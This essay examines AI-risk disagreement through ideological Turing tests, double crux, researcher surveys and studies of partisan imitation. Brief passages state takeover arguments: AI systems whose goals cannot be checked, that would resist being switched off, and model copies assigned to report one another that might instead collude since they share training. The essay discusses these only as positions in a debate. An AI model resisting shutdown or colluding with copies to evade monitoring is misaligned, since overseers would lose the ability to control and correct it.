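# Ideological Turing Tests and Double Crux in the Disagreement over AI Risk

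## What would it mean to disagree about AI risk because of values rather than evidence?

The ideological Turing test and double crux are exercises for people who disagree. In an ideological Turing test, a person speaks as if they held a view they reject, and judges try to tell them apart from people who really hold it. In a double crux, two people look for a belief they disagree about that, if changed, would change each person's mind about the main dispute. People who argue about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction have taken up both exercises, partly because after years of argument it is still unclear what kind of disagreement they are having. The two sides may expect different things to happen, in which case evidence should eventually bring them together. Or they may expect much the same things but care about them differently,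 in which case evidence will not bring them together.

### How far apart the two sides stand

In this section, a pessimist is someone who thinks an AI-caused catastrophe is fairly likely, and an optimist is someone who thinks it is very unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about as pessimistic as anyone. He and Nate Soares make their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the summary in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they argue that machine ability is not limited to the human level, and that the goals engineers specify in training will not remain the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. They add that engineers grow neural networks rather than design them, and so cannot inspect what such a system plans to do. They conclude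 that everyone will die if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods.

TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. Optimists often expect developers to fix faults as they find them, or doubt that AI systems will become nearly as powerful as Yudkowsky's argument requires. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which compiles public estimates second-hand, lists Yudkowsky at above 95% and LeCun at below 0.01%.

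Most researchers stand somewhere in between. The newest large survey of them is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by AI Impacts, a research project that has run such surveys since 2016. AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey; the median had been 5% a year earlier. The writer Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes the figures to show that the field can't agree on anything. A quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it between 25% and 100%.

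Aaron Scher of MIRI, speaking to TVW, described the survey's median answer as a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all", but a respondent could equally have had in mind a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Only about a tenth of the people it invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

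The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question before an event about AI risk. Their median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. These people had chosen to attend, so the figure is weak evidence of what other people think.

People can also give a worrying estimate and still be hopeful overall. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those respondents still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The publication Cybernews found a similar mix of views in a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare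 risc al AI* reports that about 64% of them found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect to be good. So you cannot infer what someone wants done about AI risk from their estimate of it.

### What goes into a verdict

Take the verdict that a new system is too dangerous to release. It combines a probability, namely how likely the speaker thinks it that release leads to serious harm, with an action threshold: the probability of harm above which the speaker thinks a precaution worth taking. "Too dangerous" means that the probability lies above the threshold. Where a person sets the threshold depends on what they value, since they have to weigh how bad the harm would be against what they would give up by waiting. (One can do this weighing in figures, but the idea doesn't need them.)

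Two people can therefore reach opposite conclusions by differing on either part. They may be equally unwilling to gamble, but one thinks the harm is likely and the other thinks it is remote. Or they may agree on how likely it is, but only one would accept that risk for the sake of new medicines. Someone who hears only their conclusions can't tell which kind of disagreement they have.

In ordinary speech, people often combine a probability estimate with a value judgment. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports. Calling the probability "ridiculously high" compares it with a threshold, and someone could accept the estimate without agreeing with that description.

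Institutions set thresholds too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would normally require someone to reduce it. But losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic in that study, so the harm could be far smaller than extinction, and a threshold for one kind of harm does not carry over to another.

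People can also assign different probabilities to catastrophe and still favor similar policies. One commenter on Hanania's essay argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of human extinction call for very similar policies, because either way it is sensible to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. Another points out that some low estimates may already assume that governments will step in. If a forecaster expects no disaster because she expects regulation, it would be a mistake to quote her as an authority against regulating.

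A case from September 2026 shows how hard it is to infer people's values from their actions. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, echoed the warning and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). They voiced much the same fear, but Coxon had left the company and Hubinger still worked there. Perhaps they weigh the danger differently. Or perhaps Hubinger thinks his work lowers the risk and Coxon no longer believed that his own did, which would be a disagreement about facts.

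### Four sources of disagreement

People can disagree over a verdict because they misunderstand the other side, have different evidence, use different priors or standards of argument, or hold different values. Values affect the threshold, while the other causes mostly affect the probability. Real disputes usually involve several of these causes at once.

In a misunderstanding, at least one person rejects a view that the other does not hold. LeCun calls takeover fears overblown, but he does not think AI is harmless. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will stand between people and nearly everything they read. A pessimist who tried to convince him that AI can be dangerous would be misunderstanding his position. Optimists can make the same kind of mistake if they suppose that pessimists are predicting a malevolent robot. International Business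 Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found modern AI research, talks instead about persuasion, engineered viruses and cyberattacks.

Two people can disagree about AI risk because one has seen evidence that the other hasn't. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on Anthropic after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks there. They concluded that AI development at the company, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was already going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, so hardly anyone outside the company can judge how convincing the conclusion is. One critic of the idea that AI will soon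 improve itself explosively wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, also called for far more concrete evidence. Someone who had seen the redacted pages and someone who hadn't could reach different probabilities even if they reasoned in the same way.

Priors are harder to see. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before weighing the evidence under discussion. Someone who starts from the many past scares about new technology that came to nothing will need much stronger evidence before worrying about AI than someone who starts from what has happened to other animals since humans outstripped them. People also differ in their standards of argument, meaning what they accept as a reason at all. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable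 permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, in Gothenburg, put the chance at 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Other respondents called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some said far too little is known for anyone to estimate it.

The main arguments about AI risk are public, so it would be surprising if differences in access to evidence explained all of that spread, though a poll cannot rule this out. Hinton said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, but in the same answer he called 10% a not unreasonable figure. He agrees with the respondents who thought an estimate impossible about how little anyone knows, but disagrees with them about whether one may give a number anyway.

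Two people disagree because of values if they could agree on every forecast and still want different things done. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about 8 in 10 US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Even if an official who gives priority to competing with China and a voter who gives priority to human control agreed on how likely a new system is to escape control, the official might still want to release it when the voter would not.

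Even this example doesn't cleanly separate values from predictions, because the official may believe that a delay would give China the lead while the voter doubts it. To isolate their values, we have to imagine that they also agree about China and differ only over how much losing the lead matters compared with losing control of AI. The poll doesn't isolate values either, because people can rate several goals as highly important without saying which one they would give up for another.

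### Why the source matters

Different sources of disagreement call for different remedies. If an optimist has misunderstood the pessimists, a clearer explanation of their view would help. If the two sides have seen different evidence, they need new research or access to existing research. Anthropic, for example, has said that it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. If the two sides want different things, no experiment will settle the disagreement, and they will have to bargain or vote, as societies do on other questions about how much risk to accept and for whose benefit. If they have different priors, research can narrow the gap, but slowly, because each person interprets new results in light of their prior. Research works best here when both sides have said beforehand which results would count against them.

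People who mistake a disagreement about evidence for one about values, or the reverse, are likely to handle it badly. Voting on a factual question produces a decision but doesn't change the facts. A researcher who keeps collecting data for people who differ in values won't change their minds. And a pessimist who decides too early that optimists just don't care enough about future people gives up on a disagreement that evidence might have settled.

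The ideological Turing test checks for misunderstanding. An optimist who can pass as a pessimist among pessimists is presumably not rejecting a caricature of their view. Double crux is mainly a way of finding differences in evidence. The two people look for a belief they could check, such as whether AI models really are doubling the pace of work at Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, has tried something related with groups. Neither exercise measures values directly. People who use them to find a difference in values have to argue by elimination that, because each side understands the other and no new fact seems likely to move them, they must care about different things. This argument can fail because two people who understand each other perfectly may still have started from different priors.

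## What is an ideological Turing test, and how is one run?

Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist at George Mason University, proposed the ideological Turing test in a 2011 blog post for Econlib. He was responding to Paul Krugman, a liberal economist and newspaper columnist, who had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Krugman complained that conservatives, when asked what liberals want, say that liberals want everybody to ride trains because trains make people more open to collectivism.

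Caplan doubted that liberals understood their opponents so well, but he agreed that being able to state an opposing view is a sign of good judgment. He also pointed out that a test could check Krugman's claim. He borrowed the method from the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who proposed that a judge converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test (2025)* describes both as trying to persuade the judge that they are the human. In Caplan's version, someone pretending to hold a political view takes the machine's place.

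### Caplan's chat room

Caplan suggested putting himself in a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals, all with doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as the judges. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He reasoned that everyone who earns an economics doctorate at Princeton learns some Keynesian economics, but can easily finish without learning how a libertarian differs from a conservative. He added that a fair contest has to compare similar people, such as academics with academics or entertainers with entertainers.

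The judges actually hold the view that the impostor is pretending to hold. One of Caplan's readers suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would fool other liberals much more easily than conservatives. The judges also don't know who is speaking. After Caplan (2011) drew attention to some early written attempts in a follow-up post, a reader objected that the writers had signed them, so everyone already knew their real politics. Ilya Somin, a libertarian, made one such attempt, writing as a liberal. The physicist Sean Carroll thought he did all right, but according to Preposterous Universe's *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test*, Somin admitted that his liberal sometimes seemed more interested in disputing libertarianism than in making a case of his own.

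Psychologists had tried something similar decades earlier. In a 1972 study that Econlib describes, Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical hawk would endorse and statements that a typical dove would. A second group of hawks and doves then said whether they agreed with the statements for their own side. Hawks rejected more of the hawk statements written by doves than of those written by hawks, and doves likewise rejected more of the dove statements written by hawks.

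### Libresco's essays

Krugman never accepted the bet. Leah Libresco, a blogger who was then an atheist, adapted the idea to religion. She wrote one list of questions for atheists and another for Christians. Each participant answered both, responding honestly to their own side's list and posing as a member of the other side for the second. Readers of her blog rated each anonymous set of answers as "Atheist", "Lean Atheist", "Lean Christian" or "Christian".

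Fifteen people entered the first test, in 2011. Eight were Christians, six were atheists (including Libresco), and one identified as both. In the atheist round, 1,133 atheists judged the entries. Libresco scored the four ratings from 0 for "Atheist" to 3 for "Christian", and an entry passed if its average was below 1. Patheos reports that three Christians passed. The best of them, Kat, convinced 94% of the atheist judges that she was or leaned atheist. Among the real atheists, Libresco did best, convincing 71% of the judges, and two others convinced fewer than half.

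The Christian round had only 93 Christian judges, and an entry now needed an average above 2 to pass. Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* lists only two that did. Libresco was the only one of the six atheists to pass, and Kat, who was answering honestly this time, was the only one of the eight Christians. Another atheist, Adam, failed even though he convinced 66% of the judges, a higher share than six of the eight Christians achieved, so it would be strange to say the judges saw through him. Two other atheists, Peter and Michael, convinced only about a quarter of the judges, who probably did notice something in their entries.

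The results also depended on the questions. Libresco, in *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, blames the Christians' success in the first year on her questions for the atheist round, which were dull and had answers that were easy to guess. Some judges relied on poor clues. One Catholic did well partly because atheist judges thought no Christian would enjoy a certain webcomic. Caplan, who voted, wrote on Econlib (2011) that he had taken mentions of obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist, and long discussions of the problem of evil as a sign of a fake.

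Libresco wrote odder questions for the second year, and the answers became more varied. Some atheists called each other fakes. In that year's Christian round, according to Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012), two atheists convinced 68% and 60% of the Christian judges, and the next best atheist convinced only 38%. Two real Christians got 35% and 21%. Libresco thought this might be because her Christian readers were fairly conservative and the writers weren't. Better questions didn't reliably expose impostors. A year later, two Catholics ranked above all five real atheists in the atheist round.

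A commenter on Libresco's account raised a problem with the honest entries. A Christian who knows that judges are looking for fakes may play up whatever sounds typically Christian. She can do this without lying, because any short answer leaves out most of her beliefs. The atheists then only have to imitate that stereotype. He suggested comparing the fakes with answers from Christians who didn't know they were part of a test. Libresco replied that she had told participants to be honest, but an honest person still has to choose what to emphasize.

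### Working out whether the judges noticed

Suppose 60 judges take part in Caplan's chat room test, and each names one of the six people as the impostor. If they all guess at random, each has a one in six chance of being right, so on average 10 will be right. The standard deviation is √(60 × 1/6 × 5/6), or about 2.9.

If 18 judges pick the impostor, that is nearly three standard deviations above the number expected from guessing. Guessing would produce 18 or more correct picks in fewer than one test in a hundred, so it is reasonable to conclude that the judges noticed something. If 12 judges pick the impostor, there is no such evidence, because guessing produces 12 or more correct picks about 29% of the time. But 12 correct picks don't prove that the impostor was indistinguishable from a real liberal. That result is compatible with judges picking the impostor anywhere from about 12% to 32%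 of the time, and 32% is nearly twice the rate expected from guessing.

An impostor can easily pass a test that has few judges. Suppose liberals can spot a certain impostor one time in three, which is twice the guessing rate. An organizer who wants guessing judges to raise a false alarm in fewer than one test in twenty must require at least four votes out of six to declare the impostor caught. With six judges of this skill, the impostor will still pass about nine times in ten. With 60 such judges, 16 votes are enough, and the impostor will be caught about nine times in ten. Someone who wants to show that an impostor is as convincing as a real holder therefore has to say beforehand how much better than guessing would count as noticing, and then recruit enough judges to rule out detection at that rate.

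All of this assumes that the judges vote independently, and they may not. Sixty people who read the same conversation can all be misled by the same remark about a webcomic, so the true spread is probably wider than 2.9. An eccentric liberal among the five real ones can also draw most of the votes away from the impostor. If only three of the 60 judges pick the impostor, it is most likely because the others found someone else suspicious.

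Recruiting enough judges is difficult. Libresco had over a thousand in 2011, partly because the well-known blogger Andrew Sullivan had linked to the test. In 2012 she gave each entry its own survey, and the number of judges dropped sharply as people tired of reading (*Returning to Turing Test Methodology*, Patheos, 2012). This made the scores for later entries less reliable. She counted only atheist judges in the atheist round and only Christian judges in the Christian round. She hoped to eventually replace the essays with chat logs.

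A chance level is less useful when judges rate each entry separately, as they did for Libresco. In 2013 she noted that judges who chose among the four ratings at random would call an entry "Very Likely Atheist" 25% of the time. But three of the five real atheists got that rating less often than that, according to Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013). It makes more sense to compare an impostor with people who really hold the view and answered the same questions. *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) built this comparison into its pass rule. Participants wrote reasons for a position they rejected, and they passed if people who held that position agreed with those reasons at least as much as with reasons from their own side. The raters did not have to guess who had written each reason.

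Another solution is to show judges a mix of real and fake statements and ask which are real. Trusting judges, who call nearly everything real, will then get most of the real statements right without any skill. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* corrects for this with d-prime. This measure takes the share of real statements that a judge calls real and the share of fake statements that the judge calls real, converts each into standard deviations on a normal curve, and subtracts the second from the first. A judge who calls 90% of both the real and the fake statements real scores zero, as does one who flips a coin.

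### One argument, five treatments

People often confuse the ideological Turing test with other ways of treating an opponent's argument. The differences are easier to see with an example. An optimist about AI says, "Developers will find dangerous faults while AI systems are still weak, and they'll fix them, just as engineers made flying safe by learning from crashes." A pessimist wants to respond.

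In an ideological Turing test, the pessimist would write as an optimist, alongside real optimists, and other optimists would judge the answers. She might write: "Every fault so far has turned up in testing or in an embarrassing accident that we survived, and then somebody fixed it. I'd need a reason to think the next one will be different." If the judges can ask questions, she also has to answer as an optimist on points her opponent never mentioned, such as a fault that testers missed.

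In a restatement check she speaks as herself: "You think that serious faults will show up before AI systems can do much damage, so there will be time to fix them. Is that right?" The optimist can say yes or correct her. This is much easier to organize, since it needs no judges or other participants, but it is a weaker test. She can succeed by rearranging his words, and he may accept a vague summary out of politeness. Restating can also go badly. A commenter on Bensinger's post, discussed below, imagined someone who hears "it's raining outside" and earnestly asks whether the speaker means some sort of precipitation.

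Steelmanning means building the strongest case for a position, whether or not its holders would recognize it. The pessimist might find the comparison with aircraft weak, because a crash leaves the rest of humanity alive to learn from it. She could replace it with the argument that companies can't sell systems that disobey their customers, so they have a commercial reason to find faults early, even without accidents. The new argument may be stronger, but the optimist may never have believed it.

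The principle of charity is the rule that people should interpret others' words in the most reasonable way those words allow. When the optimist says "Developers will find dangerous faults", the pessimist could take him to mean that they will find every one, which is easy to refute. A charitable reader would take him to mean that they will find the worst ones in time. Unlike a steelman, a charitable reading is supposed to be what the speaker meant, though people also use "charity" for improving an argument or just for being kind.

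Rapoport's rules tell a critic what to do before criticizing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set them out and credited them to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The first, which Brand and colleagues quote, is to restate the other person's position so well that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic should then list any points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mention anything she has learned from the other person before objecting. After restating the other side's position, our pessimist might agree that testing has caught many faults and admit that she had underrated how much survivable accidents can teach. Then she could object that a capable system might behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Unlike an ideological Turing test, the rules don't require the critic to pretend to hold the other person's view.

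### Should you try to pass the test or improve the argument?

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, thinks people rely too much on charity and steelmanning. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), he argues that conversations should mostly be about learning how things are, trying to pass each other's ideological Turing tests, and looking for cruxes. He says that what a person believes is a factual question, and that steelmanning replaces that belief with a different one. This makes it harder to understand the person, and harder for either of them to notice a mistake in the original belief.

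Bensinger objects to the word "charity" because it conflates being friendly with having accurate beliefs about other people. This lets people dismiss an objection as "uncharitable" when it simply makes their view look bad. He favors friendliness and guarding against the urge to caricature opponents, but he wants to keep both separate from the question of what those opponents think. He also quotes Holden Karnofsky, cofounder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who found that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

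Bensinger's recommendation differs slightly from Caplan's test. He says he cares whether someone can correctly describe another person's beliefs and reasoning, not whether they can imitate that person's jargon or way of talking. Carefully checking a restatement of those beliefs and reasoning might be enough for that. His argument supports understanding opponents before answering them, but gives much less reason to gather judges and hide an impostor among people who really hold the view.

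The strongest reply is Zack M. Davis's *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). Davis says he is usually much more interested in the world than in other people's beliefs about it. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think he should spend time learning how. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass as him before they point out his errors, because fewer of them would bother. Steelmanning, by contrast, comes naturally to anyone who wants the truth. If someone makes a flawed criticism of his view and he can see how to repair it, he may find a real weakness in the view. Programmers routinely do this when they accept a colleague's suggestion with changes.

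Davis concedes that people sometimes make an argument worse while believing they have improved it, and that attempting the ideological Turing test is then a good remedy. A commenter on his post thinks this happens more often than Davis allows, because people leave out reasons that seem obvious to them or take too long to explain. An outsider who repairs only what they said may therefore be working on the less important part. Davis replies in the comments that someone who would do very badly on the test should say "I don't get it" instead of trying to steelman. But he thinks people can often understand an argument well enough to improve it without being able to write as its author would.

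Which of them is right depends on what you want to find out. If you're trying to decide whether advanced AI is dangerous, you should want the best arguments on each side, including ones nobody has made yet, and Davis is right that passing as an optimist won't supply those. Another commenter on Bensinger's post noted that people who find the first arguments for AI risk unconvincing may never look into the subject further, which leaves their side's case underdeveloped. A pessimist who imitated them perfectly would reproduce those gaps. But to find out why optimists and pessimists disagree, you need to know what they believe. A steelman can hide that, because the pessimist may refute, or even accept, an argument that didn't lead the optimist to their view.

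## Does passing an ideological Turing test show understanding?

An optimist could prepare to pass as a pessimist in several ways. He could learn the pessimists' vocabulary, such as "takeoff" for a rapid rise in AI ability. He could study their arguments until he can give each step and the usual replies to critics. Or he could try to work out why those arguments convince the people who accept them, so that he temporarily sees the danger as they do. Any of these might get him past the judges, so we can't tell from a pass which of them he has managed.

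Someone who has only memorized the words of an argument will usually struggle to explain them. It is harder to notice when someone knows an argument but doesn't see its appeal. An atheist can know a proof of God's existence by heart and still be baffled that it persuaded anyone. Similarly, an optimist about AI may be able to explain each step of Yudkowsky's case and still not see why it worries people.

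### Seeing a view from the inside

The philosopher Michael Hannon, in *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy* (2020), uses the term "empathetic understanding" for what this optimist lacks. He explains it mainly through simulation theory, which holds that we understand other people by imagining that we have their beliefs and desires while setting our own aside. If you imagine wanting bread and believing that a certain supermarket is the best place nearby to get it, you can see why someone would go there. Political choices are harder to understand. To understand why a man voted for Donald Trump, Hannon says, you have to find out what he thought was desirable about it and be able to see his goal as a good one from his point of view.

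Hannon doubts that argument often changes people's minds about deeply held political views. He thinks democratic discussion can be worth having even when it leaves everyone's opinions no more accurate, because people may come away understanding each other. He recommends Caplan's test, which he renames the political Turing test, as a way to check whether they do. He calls it a useful heuristic but admits that it isn't a perfect criterion. It is at least a better way than speculation to judge someone's claim to understand the other side.

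His examples of failure are crude, though. A Democrat who says that Republicans voted for Trump "because they are stupid" would rightly fail, but she hasn't even learned the Republicans' arguments. Her failure doesn't show that people who pass the test understand the view as its holders do.

Hannon accepts that it may be impossible to imagine being someone whose life has gone very differently from yours, and that people are sometimes wrong about why they hold their own views. Scudder (2014) makes a similar objection to theories of democracy that rely on empathy, arguing that we fail to reach this kind of understanding with the people most different from us. Sodoma and Sharp (2025), in *Beyond Dichotomies*, think empathy can still help us understand someone's point of view, but they accept that it is sometimes better to listen without it. An optimist who can't imagine being frightened of AI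 can still ask a pessimist which part of the argument frightens her, and take her answer seriously.

### Passing without understanding

An ideological Turing test can be easy to pass. Experimental History reports an experiment from 2019 in which 902 Democrats and Republicans, recruited online, each wrote at least 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers assigned the party at random, so about half the writers had to lie, and they offered a bonus to anyone who convinced most readers. Another 746 partisans then read 16 statements each and guessed which were real, also for money. Neither Democrats nor Republicans did better than chance at picking out the fake members of their own party.

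Experimental History takes this to suggest that each party understands the other about as well as it understands itself. But some other results suggest that the readers were weak judges. They were no better at judging statements from their own party than statements from the other, which is odd if holding a view helps you recognize it. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and they called too many statements real. A statistical program sorted about 70% of the statements correctly, so the fakes differed from the real statements in some way that readers missed. That difference may have come from lying rather than from misunderstanding the other party.

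The statements were also short. Most Americans have heard which party supports abortion rights and which wants less immigration, and filling 100 words doesn't take much more than that. One commenter pointed out that anybody can write "I am a Republican", and asked how different a paragraph is. He wanted judges to be able to ask questions.

Brand and colleagues' experiment also rewarded familiar reasons. They asked 600 people to give three reasons for their own position and three for the opposite one, on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit. Another 1,200 people then rated how far they agreed with the reasons. A reason written for the other side passed only if it did at least as well as the average reason from people who held that position. About 54% passed on vaccines, about 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. Some of the real reasons must have fallen below that average too, so it is hard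 to say whether these rates are high or low.

Brand and colleagues deliberately asked for reasons the other side would give, good or bad, so a person who had heard the usual slogans could do well. They also edited the reasons before anyone rated them, putting them in the first person and cutting the insults. One writer had described opponents of vaccination as idiots who think they will become magnetic, but the raters saw a sincere statement of that belief. In Caplan's chat room, the insult would have immediately exposed the writer as an impostor.

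People don't always do this well. In Yeomans's *The straw man effect* (2022), partisans on both sides of the American health care debate were given an incentive to accurately describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare. According to Experimental History, they weren't good at it. Experimental History raises the possibility that listing arguments is harder than writing a whole statement, but Brand and colleagues' participants also listed arguments and did fairly well. The topic may matter more, since health insurance is complicated, as is AI.

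### A question the optimist hasn't prepared for

An optimist could memorize the case for AI takeover and pose as a pessimist. He would say that companies will build systems more capable than people, that nobody can check those systems' goals, and that a system with the wrong goals would resist being switched off. The real pessimists might find nothing wrong with his answer. But then one of them might raise an objection the optimist has never come across: "Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of its model and tells each one to report the others if they misbehave. Wouldn't a takeover need all thousand to keep quiet?"

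He replies that a superintelligence would find a way around it. Pessimists do say things like this, but he could have said the same about any safeguard. A real pessimist would be more likely to ask why we should expect the copies to behave differently from one another. They came out of the same training, so if one has a dangerous goal, the others probably do too, and they would have little reason to report each other. She might also concede that the scheme would catch faults that appear in only a few copies. The optimist has already said that nobody can check what these systems want, which should have made him wonder whether the guards are any safer than the system they are guarding. This doesn't occur to him because he has only practiced reciting the argument.

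Judges can look for this gap by asking questions that the standard texts don't cover. They could describe a new safeguard, as here, or ask which of the usual arguments for pessimism the speaker would give up first. The real pessimists should answer the same questions, because some of them will struggle too.

A made-up example shows how much follow-up questions could help. Suppose 200 optimists take the test. Half of them understand pessimism from the inside, and 90 of these pass. The other half only know the arguments, but 60 of them also pass. So 60% of the 150 who pass have the deeper understanding, compared with 50% of everyone who took the test, and passing is only weak evidence of it. If follow-up questions cut the number who pass knowing only the arguments from 60 to 20, and the other group does as well as before, the figure rises to 82% (90 out of 110).

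Questions might not work so well in practice. Experimental History proposes trying them in a future experiment, but warns that people may not know what to ask and everybody may start to look suspicious when questioned.

### Failing despite understanding

A person can also understand a view and fail the test. The optimist might give the right reasons in the style of a company memo, and the judges might decide that no pessimist writes like that. Bensinger doesn't ask people to imitate jargon, so he would not hold the style against the optimist.

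A low pass rate can come from the pass rule rather than from poor understanding. Under one of Brand and colleagues' two rules, a reason passed if the people who held the position agreed or strongly agreed with it. Only 32% of the reasons vegans wrote against veganism passed, compared with 71% of the reasons non-vegans wrote for it. But the non-vegan raters were lukewarm about all the reasons on their own side, perhaps because not being vegan is the default for most people and they have never needed a reason for it. Even the reasons written by other non-vegans scored an average of 4.49 out of 7. When Brand and colleagues compared each reason with that average, vegans and non-vegans both passed 71% of the time.

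The same could happen with AI. Someone who has never worried about it may not have an argument for being calm, and may be indifferent to every argument a pessimist writes on his behalf.

People are also often wrong about their own side. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) asked 2,212 Americans to fill in a questionnaire about moral values. Participants answered some parts as themselves and others as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. They tended to get the direction of the differences right. Liberals do care more about preventing harm and about fairness, and conservatives more about loyalty, authority and purity. But participants exaggerated the size of the differences. On a six-point scale, the imagined liberal and conservative were an average of 1.41 points apart, while the real groups were 0.57 apart. Even people who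 called themselves strongly liberal and strongly conservative differed by only 0.98.

Participants exaggerated about their own side as well as their opponents. Liberals overestimated how much other liberals care about harm and fairness, and conservatives guessed this more accurately than liberals did. Overall, liberals were the least accurate about both sides. The participants were volunteers on a research website, and more than half were liberals, but the exaggeration also appeared when Graham and colleagues compared the guesses with answers from a nationally representative survey. Some participants may have taken "typical" to mean a model party member rather than an average one, which would explain part of the exaggeration.

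A liberal judge with this picture of liberals might accept an impostor who exaggerates and reject one who describes the average liberal accurately. If people who disagree about AI exaggerate in the same way, they will be too quick to attribute their disagreement to values.

This problem gets worse when a camp has no typical member. Yudkowsky thinks a catastrophe is almost certain, while many researchers who worry about AI are hopeful overall. An optimist who perfectly imitates one of these researchers could easily fail if the judges expect someone like Yudkowsky. An organizer could avoid this by telling the optimist which kind of pessimist to imitate and choosing judges of that kind.

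### Moderation and changes of mind

Experimental History found no sign that moderates, whose views are closer to the other side's, do better at the test. Writers who identified strongly with their party were just as convincing when they posed as the other side, and strong partisans were no worse at judging the statements. Hannon, however, concludes that the most politically active citizens are the least likely to pass. Citing the political scientist Diana Mutz, he says that they rarely talk to people who disagree with them and are worse at explaining opposing views. Both could be right, because a person can feel strongly about a party without being active in politics. But Brand and colleagues found no evidence that people who said they often discussed the topic with opponents were more likely to pass.

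Participants who passed had a slightly kinder view of their opponents. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed, under the rule that made vegans look bad. Under the fairer rule, the figures were 58% and 56%. Participants gave these opinions before they wrote their reasons, so the figures can't show that taking the test changed anyone's attitude. Brand and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind about the topic.

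Understanding a view might pull people toward it. Hannon notes that it is hard to keep seeing things from someone's perspective without coming to regard it as at least somewhat appropriate. He worries about this when the perspective is a terrorist's.

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, tested whether people do move. They randomly assigned 203 students to defend either their own view or the opposite one on divisive issues such as abortion law. The students either wrote a statement or, after 25 minutes of preparation, debated someone in an anonymous text chat. Other participants judged who had the better argument and who was pretending, and a student had to do well on both counts to win.

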